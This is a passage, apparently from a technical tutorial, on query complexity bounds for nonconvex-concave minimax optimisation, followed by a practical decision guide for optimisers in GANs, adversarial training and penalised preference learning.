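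It takes fewer queries to reach a weaker goal, a point where each player's own gradient is small (or, at a boundary, where no allowed direction offers much improvement). Pan, Zheng and Li (2026) also consider this goal in *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*. It allows a penalty of order ε instead of ε², so κ is only of order 1/ε and the number of queries is of order 1/ε^2.5. They proved that no deterministic first-order method can improve on this exponent or on the 1/ε³ for the worst-case loss, and gave a method that attains both.

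In GANs and adversarial training of neural networks, the second player's problem is not concave either. The lower bounds still apply to these wider classes of problems, because the classes include the concave case, but the matching upper bounds do not. As with one objective, the worst case is a poor predictor of how long real training takes.

### A short decision guide

1. Does the game rotate? Near the current parameters, compute the products Jv and Jᵀv, each of which takes about as much work as one or two gradients. They are equal when there is a single objective and opposite in a bilinear game. If they nearly agree, the optimisers for one objective are a reasonable choice. If they point in opposite directions, avoid simultaneous updates and positive momentum. Alternating updates with zero momentum cost nothing extra, and an optimistic step needs only one stored gradient. Extragradient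 is worth testing next, at equal compute.

2. How noisy are the gradients? Compare the gradients of two batches at the same parameters. If they differ by as much as their own length, try a larger batch before a more elaborate optimiser. With extragradient, also try one batch for both steps, or a trial step larger than the update. A moving average of the weights is cheap enough to keep in any case, and testing it alongside the last iterate shows which is better. Variance reduction makes most sense late in a run that would otherwise collapse.

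3. Is a penalty acceptable? If staying near a reference model is desirable anyway, as in preference learning, choose β first, because it sets both the solution and the rate. A strong enough penalty lets even plain steps converge. If only the unpenalised solution will do, β has to shrink as the required accuracy increases, and the linear rate gives way to a number of updates of order 1/ε.
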